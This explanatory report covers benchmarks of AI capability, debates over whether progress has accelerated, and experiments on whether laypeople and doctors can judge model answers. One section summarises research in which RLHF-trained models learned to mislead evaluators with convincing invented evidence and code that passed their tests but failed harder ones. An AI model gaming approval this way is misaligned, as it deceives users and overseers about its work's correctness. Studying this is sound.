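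The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judgement than it seems, because nearly all the projects failed. Evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex. They do audit every success to catch work that evaluators accepted by mistake.

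By July 2026, the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) These three models had better conditions than earlier ones, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it improved. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore probably comes from the setup. The setup is less likely to explain the gaps between the three models, because they all used it.

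Human graders are still necessary for these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using the software this requires.

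### Why the two tests disagree

In the first results, GPT-5 beat professionals on 39% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The freelance projects take longer, but that explains less of the gap than it seems to. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates weren't lower for projects that took people longer, and for some models they were slightly higher. Models fail at tasks a professional does fairly quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game, but finish some coding tasks that would take a person hours.

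APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, also counts against task length as the main explanation. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts only about two hours. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with GDPval's 74% on tasks more than three times as long. Its developers deliberately made the tasks hard for models and surrounded the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

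The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the results are usually text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index is mostly visual and audio work, which models are generally weaker at. Its designers also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, including back-end programming. Models are good at programming, so including it would probably have raised their scores.

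The limited software available to the models also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. At first, the models had one hour per project and few of the programs a designer would use. After the organisers extended the time and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

Both tests count work that is as good as the professional's, so their pass marks are similar and their scores differ mainly because they sample different work. Neither sample represents the whole economy. Headlines from February 2026 could report that models match professionals 74% of the time or that they can do 4% of remote work, and either would be misleading without a description of the tasks.

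### What a shared unit leaves out

Working time is most useful for comparing progress in fields where longer tasks are harder for models. It can show that models' time horizons doubled several times in contest mathematics while doubling once in self-driving, which a percentage score cannot show. It fails for the varied projects of the Remote Labor Index, a serious problem for a unit meant to compare fields. An extra hour of programming work usually means more steps to get right, but when programming is compared with animation, the kind of skill required affects difficulty more than the number of hours does.

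Expert grading works in different fields, but it compares models with whatever professionals in each field normally produce. A model with a 50% win rate in two fields does work about as good as a professional's in each, but it may not be equally able in both, because the usual standard may be much higher in one. Win rates will also saturate unless graders start comparing models with stronger work than a typical professional's.

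All of these tests leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to turn into self-contained tasks. GDPval has no physical work, no conversations with colleagues and no tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with a client. These omissions matter more in some fields than in others. Written advice is a large part of a lawyer's job, while paperwork is a small part of a nurse's, so equal scores in law and nursing would cover very different shares of the two jobs.

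Testing a model on an organisation's ordinary work avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. The models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, both meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart's answer to whether AI can automate Epoch's jobs is "not yet". Eleven tasks from one research group can't represent other fields, but a hospital or law firm could run the same kind of test on its own work if it has experts who can mark the results.

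## Has progress since 2023 been faster or slower?

The best scores hardly moved for a year after GPT-4, although rival models were catching up. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. No other model scored higher until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.9 in February 2024. Mantell and Stewart call this GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. METR's time horizons also barely changed, from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes for the November version.

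### The case for diminishing returns

By April 2024, some people thought rapid progress was ending. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted MMLU scores for OpenAI's models in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The scores rose by a large amount from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but changed very little from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the company's latest update. Several other models had matched GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead.

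Marcus was replying to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study Mollick cited had instead measured how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling. A developer can halve the computing power needed to reach a given score without making the model more capable.

Marcus himself raised the main objection to his MMLU chart. A model at 85% can't gain another 30 points, so progress has to look slower near the top. Faulty questions might put the real ceiling at about 95%, but his gut feeling was that models hadn't reached it. He also found a big gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one to GPT-4 Turbo on Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. A ceiling can't explain the smaller gain there, because models were still far below good human players.

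Marcus described the previous year accurately, but the pause didn't last. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 142.3 on the ECI in December 2024, more than 15 points above Claude 3 Opus. MMLU scores still had some room to rise too, since o3 later reached 93%. Marcus also complained that models still made things up and committed stupid errors, and a higher index score doesn't show that those problems were fixed.

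### Ranking and index points

The table shows selected ECI records. The last column gives the average rise since the row above, as a yearly rate.

| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

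The values differ slightly between editions of the index. A later one gives o1 142.7, for example.

Rankings are only weak evidence that progress has been faster since early 2024, because the lead also changes more often when more companies compete. No model since GPT-4 has held the top place for as long, and the lead still changes often. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's separate index, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes another frontier model that OpenAI has released since GPT-6 Astra.

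In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) says leading benchmarks show capabilities accelerating, and connects this with reasoning models such as o1. It estimates that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A secondhand summary, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, gives the rates as roughly 15.5 points a year after that date and 8 before. These figures are more informative if the steps between index points are roughly equal.

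This acceleration is much larger if the early period starts just after GPT-4. The record rose by only about one point in the eleven months after GPT-4, so an early rate of 8 points a year presumably includes the jump to GPT-4 itself.

The best score in the table rose 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1 and 24.7 points in the 21 months after it, so progress was about 50% faster in the second period. This acceleration is smaller than Epoch's estimate, but splitting the table at o1 counts the quiet year together with the burst that followed it instead of on its own.

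### Task length

METR's 50% horizons from January 2026 also show a slow start and rapid growth afterwards.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
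| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Later figures were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across those released since 2023, and every 89 days across those released since 2024. The slowest of these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and the fastest by about 17.

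Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. On the newer collection, the revised estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The choice of tasks also affects how GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 compares with GPT-4's advance over GPT-3. Epoch AI used METR's older figures and found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's (5.2 doublings), while GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's (4.6 doublings). On the newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's (5.9 doublings), but METR didn't retest GPT-3 on them. On this measure, the two advances were similar in size, and GPT-5's took a little less time.

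A blog post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts, very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. METR's results up to Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, show no such slowdown, but its tasks were already too short to measure the best models well.

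### Could newer tests create the acceleration?

The ECI and METR's time horizon seem to agree. Epoch AI reported that, when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. METR's trend changed by a similar amount at about the same time.

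Lewis suggests in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that both measures may instead share a fault. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are best at these tasks, so adding such tests could tilt a supposedly general index towards their strengths.

Lewis also found that the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. In the ECI's equation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch's method puts on large values. He objects to the index's assumption of a single curve, and if that assumption is wrong, sharper tests could show up in the index as faster progress.

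METR's collection may also join two different kinds of task. About a quarter of its tasks are single short actions in software, and most of the others are longer projects. As with all-or-nothing marking of multi-step answers, a small improvement on each action produces a large improvement on whole projects. If a project takes 50 actions, a model that gets 97% of them right will finish about 22% of projects, and one that gets 99% right will finish about 61%. Scores would therefore rise faster once models reached the longer tasks, even if the models improved steadily.

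METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks, so better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When someone changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about a quarter, because the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive. The change in slope coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which could have caused a real acceleration. He cites WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, because progress on it did not speed up in 2024, but that is only one test. Progress on Epoch's set of mathematics benchmarks did speed up. Lewis thinks the change in slope may be smaller there, as his explanation predicts, but admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

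A tilt towards reasoning also can't raise the index unless models are improving quickly at reasoning. If that happened, the acceleration was real but narrower than an acceleration in "general capability". The sharper slopes are a more serious problem because they could make steady improvement look like acceleration, even within mathematics or coding.

A separate analysis supports part of Lewis's argument about METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a person needs adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly harder for models. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

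Given this result, progress still seems to have accelerated, but later. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easy stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top by February 2025. METR's figures imply about four doublings between November 2023 and February 2025, roughly one every 3.7 months, and about three of them were in the easy stretch. Over the next nine months, the horizon doubled at almost the same rate, but on tasks where each doubling was harder to achieve. If Fithian is right, METR's chart probably exaggerates progress in 2024 relative to 2025.

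Errors in the human times are a less likely cause of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and for their failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

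The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. The reanalysis also doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, because correct human times wouldn't make the two kinds of task separate models equally sharply. A direct test would be to run models from 2023 and 2026 on one fixed set of benchmarks with similar slopes.

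### Did progress speed up again in late 2025?

Progress may since have accelerated further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible.

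The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. METR saw the internal results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly that evidence supports the conclusion.

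Another explanation, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind and catches up must improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier advances at a constant pace. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

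The best public models show no second acceleration of this size. The top ECI score rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the average of 15.5 since Claude 3 Opus. Released models may later improve at Anthropic's pace, but the evidence that this pace has nearly doubled comes from one company and one index.

### How long new tests last

Epoch AI designed Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, to stay difficult for models much longer than it did. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By June, GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

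The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected faulty problems in Tier 4 in June 2026. The corrected version has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means solving all but one. The corrections could have raised scores, but they can't explain the rise from 75% to 98%, because all three later models were tested on the corrected version.

By one measure, models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in even less time. The test is a set of small interactive worlds whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

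GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method for managing which information stays available to the model, and 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare companies. Even the lower score is a very large rise in under six months, but it leaves more than a third of the available score unearned.

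Humanity's Last Exam has stayed useful for longer. It came out in early 2025, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 53%, by Claude Fable 5, which had refused and fallen back on another model in 9% of tasks. The 68% that Claude Opus 5.5 later scored on HLE-Diamond doesn't continue this trend, because the questions are different. METR's tasks were useful for a much shorter time. METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated.

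Tests can have short lifetimes because their score curves are steep, even if progress isn't faster. On the ECI's curve, raising a score from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units of ability if the slope is 1, but only 2.9 if the slope is 2. At a constant rate of progress, newer tests with slopes 1.5 to 2 times as large would have lifetimes a third to a half shorter.

The contrast with MMLU is larger than that. The best MMLU score rose from 43.9% (GPT-3) to 93% (o3) in almost five years, a gain of about 2.8 in log-odds, while Tier 4 scores gained about 6.7 in 14 months. Even a slope several times as steep would leave Tier 4 ahead, so progress in advanced mathematics seems to have been exceptionally fast. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, is a reason not to assume that other fields progressed as quickly.

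### Breadth of skill

GPT-4's exam gains seem to have come mainly from better text prediction, which helps with many subjects at once. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the later improvement in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

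In November 2026, METR published new results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for AI research, which, according to its full title, are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. The models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

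Models also struggled to learn from experience when Epoch tested them on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game (Mantell and Stewart, July 2026). This is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories in the ten-area comparison with people.

Models have gained other skills since 2023. GPT-5 can process sound, which GPT-4 couldn't, and models no longer clearly fail at operating a computer, as they still did in 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The speed of improvement varies greatly from one kind of work to another.

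Progress on companies' everyday research tasks also looks slower than progress on benchmarks. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted.

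Experts working on familiar projects may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which could explain part of the gap. That difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers may also give a better model harder work, so its success rate could stay flat while its ability rose. Slow growth in these figures therefore doesn't prove that the models stopped improving, but it does mean that the faster pace on benchmarks since 2024 may not hold for ordinary work, even in AI research, where models have had the most practice.

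## Can people judge a model's answer in a field they do not know?

The testers who produced all these scores had an answer key or an expert to mark the work. A tenant who asks a model whether her landlord can evict her has neither. If she knew housing law well enough to spot a mistake in the reply, she would have had little need to ask. A housing lawyer could check the reply but has much less use for it. This section calls the tenant a non-expert, meaning someone who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer in the field in question, so the lawyer is also a non-expert when she asks about a rash.

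The tenant can't tell from a model's high average score whether the answer she got is right. If the model answers 95% of questions about housing law correctly, about one answer in 20 is wrong, and hers could be one of them.

### What checking gains and loses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and is right 95% of the time. A person who accepts every answer will accept 5 wrong ones on average. Rejecting 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would reduce the accepted errors to 3, but the person would also lose an average of 9.5 correct answers.

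Whether that is a good trade depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let a be the model's accuracy, d the share of wrong answers the user catches, and f the share of right answers she rejects. Checking is worthwhile if

cost of an accepted error / cost of a lost right answer > a × f / ((1 − a) × d)

In the example, the right-hand side is 9.5 / 2 = 4.75, so accepting a wrong answer has to be nearly five times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is probably true of a drug dose but not of a recipe. The ratio also depends on what the user does next, because rejecting a right answer does little harm if she then rings a pharmacist, but a lot if she has nobody else to ask.

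The same skill at checking becomes less useful as models improve:

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per 100 answers | Right answers lost | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 2 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 25 |

A user's approval is evidence that an answer is right only if she approves right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise from 19 to 1 to 28.5 to 1, which raises the probability from 95% to 96.6%. Of the answers she rejects, 83% are still right.

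### Medical answers of known accuracy

To estimate this ratio for real people, researchers need answers whose accuracy they know. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had sent to doctors on an online health service and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four doctors then rated the model's answers. The researchers classed an answer as low accuracy if most of the doctors said "maybe" or worse when asked whether it was accurate. By that rule, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

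In one test, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with an answer from GPT-3 or a doctor, without knowing which. They judged 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were therefore only about 1.09 times as likely to approve a high-accuracy GPT-3 answer as a low-accuracy one (0.95 / 0.87), and would have done almost as well by accepting every answer. A reader's approval would raise the chance that a GPT-3 answer was highly accurate from 56% to 58%. If people judged a 95% accurate model in the same way, approval would raise the chance that an answer was accurate from 95% to 95.4%.

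They also said they would follow the advice in low-accuracy answers almost as readily as the advice in high-accuracy ones. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.85 and 4.00, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The low-accuracy label may be too harsh, though. When Shekar and colleagues asked other doctors to rate the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors on the website. Doctors who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers much lower. The four doctors who set the original labels seem to have known the source, so some "low accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than their label, and the public may have judged them better than it appears. The readers were also only imagining themselves as patients, and people with real symptoms might read more carefully.

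Readers' preference for GPT-3 over doctors is weaker evidence than their failure to separate good answers from bad, because several of the doctors' published replies are terse and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand. A patient seeing a doctor in person can also ask them to explain an unclear reply.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small test with newer models in which lay readers also distinguished poorly between answers. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and with little difference. The ChatGPT replies that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand,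 but laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini replies that doctors considered more accurate. With only ten laypeople, whose average age was about 25, the test can't establish how well the public judges medical advice.

Non-experts may also be unable to supply the facts the model needs. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. When the cases were written in ordinary prose, the models chose the right level of urgency 84.7% of the time if the description included objective data, but only 72.6% if it gave symptoms alone. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the figures were 82.5% and 65.8%. Most of the models' mistakes with objective data were overestimates of urgency, but with symptoms alone they underestimated it slightly more often than they overestimated it.

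Most people asking from home can describe their symptoms but have no examination findings, so an average score that includes cases with findings overstates how well the model would do for them. The test also used cases written in advance, so it doesn't measure what happens in a real exchange, where a worried person may forget a symptom but the model may also ask about it.

### Legal advice from a model or a lawyer

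*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from British lawyers. The researchers wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people had asked online. UK residents rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

| What participants knew | People | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
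|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred the model's advice to the lawyers' when they didn't know the source. When they did know, the difference was not significant, so the label gave the lawyers no clear advantage. The preference was small, at most half a point on a nine-point scale. The lawyers were unpaid and had been asked to be brief, so their answers may be less helpful than those a paying client would get.

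In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a model or a lawyer had written each answer, and did better than chance. GPT-3's medical answers had been harder to recognise, with guesses right only about half the time. But being able to tell that a model wrote an answer does not mean someone can spot its mistakes.

The ratings measure willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so they don't prove that people preferred worse advice. The difference matters in one published example, where a homeowner was building a metal fence and the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The model treated the refusal as evidence that the fence broke the rules, cited several sections of planning law, and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence of permitted height normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house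 is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park.

If the lawyer is right, the homeowner should next find out whether the house has special protection. The model mentioned conservation areas only in passing. Someone who doesn't know planning law sees two fluent paragraphs that both cite legislation, and has little reason to notice that only one raises the question that decides the case.

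### Wrong answers that look right

Users could manage a model's mistakes more easily if they could predict where it would make them. If models failed only on hard questions, for example, people could safely trust them on easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to do better on questions that people find easy. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not make them reliable on any range of easy questions.

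Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer. A refusal is frustrating, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, highlighted its finding that larger and more extensively trained models tend to give plausible wrong answers instead. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that user supervision isn't the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

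One possible cause is that developers train models on human approval. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so if they miss a certain kind of mistake, the language model may learn to make it.

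In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

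Training made the models' answers more popular with the evaluators but hardly more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, and how often they misjudged answers overall, whether right or wrong. The two reading rows are for different reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All answers misjudged, before → after |
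|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

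The evaluators' comments and the answers suggest that training made the reading model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and finished by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, the programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A faulty program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its faults were much easier to spot.

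Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, rather than using human ratings directly, because they had noticed that students wrote only two or three simple tests per program. This reward imitated the students' judgements fairly well, but a model could exploit it by writing programs that passed those two tests and failed harder ones. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem comes from rewarding the appearance of correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

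It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models. Both models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Developers also now use automatic checks in mathematics and coding, which come closer to rewarding correctness. Computers can't check most legal or medical advice this way, so approval may matter more in those fields, but the experiment didn't cover them.

The evaluators were also short of time rather than strictly non-experts, since they could read the passage or run the program. With an hour, they might have caught many more mistakes, but that extra time may not help someone who doesn't know what a correct answer would look like.

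Users may be no worse off when a model's mistakes are harder to spot, if it also makes fewer of them. A user who catches 40% of the errors of a 95% accurate model accepts 3 errors in 100 answers. If the next model is 99% accurate but she catches only 10% of its errors, she accepts 0.9 per 100. In the experiment, training raised approval without a compensating gain in accuracy, whereas a new commercial model usually raises both.

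### Do experts do better?

Doctors sometimes miss a model's mistakes even in their own specialty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the doctors saw an answer from Meta's Llama-4 Scout, with sources, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

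Doctors switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors used judgement rather than simply deferring to the model, but still gave up a right answer for a wrong one too often.

The published counts also let us compare the doctors with the user in the 95% example. The model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, about a third, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, about 10%. These rates are close to the 40% and 10% in the example. Because the doctors were specialists, a tenant or a patient would probably do worse than the example assumes.

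The doctors scored 82.6%, but would have scored 87.5% by accepting every answer the model gave. Having a person check a fairly accurate model can therefore lower the number of right answers, even when that person is an expert. This doesn't make accepting every answer a good policy in a clinic. The questions came from medical benchmarks, where each has one best answer and every mistake counts the same, and the model could do worse on patients whose cases are less neatly described.

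Llama-4 Scout was not one of the strongest models available. On a harder set of open-ended questions, without the search tool that supplied the sources, Llama 4 answered 51.3% correctly and GPT-5 answered 77.1%. Except for the small comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the other experiments on human judgement used even older models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues followed up their 2024 paper with dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but they describe these as anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how common they are. All of this work predates the frontier models of autumn 2026, so people may miss those models' mistakes more or less often.

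### What people trust, and when they check

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults on how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots. It found that 69.0% trusted it at least somewhat on legal matters and 66.9% on health, but fewer than one in five trusted it "very much" on either topic. Trust was much lower for advice on personal relationships, at 37.6%, although most people have some experience of their own to check that advice against. On both law and health, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots.

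The sample probably overstates how familiar the public is with chatbots. The respondents came from an online research panel, and 92.7% of them had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Since regular users had roughly three to four and a half times the odds of trusting chatbots, the public as a whole may trust them somewhat less than the sample does.

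Regular users may trust chatbots more because the answers turn out well, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. The survey can't separate these explanations. Experience is also an unreliable guide to accuracy in an unfamiliar field, because people may not notice the mistakes. A homeowner who takes down a lawful fence on bad advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and may trust the next answer a little more.

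These survey responses show how much people trust a model's answers on average. They can't measure over-reliance, which means accepting an answer when it is wrong. Someone can reasonably trust a chatbot on health in general and still doubt what it has just told her about her child's medicine. Her general trust should depend on how often the model is right about questions like hers. She should trust a particular answer more or less than that only if she has further evidence about it, and the experiments suggest that how convincing an answer seems is very weak evidence.

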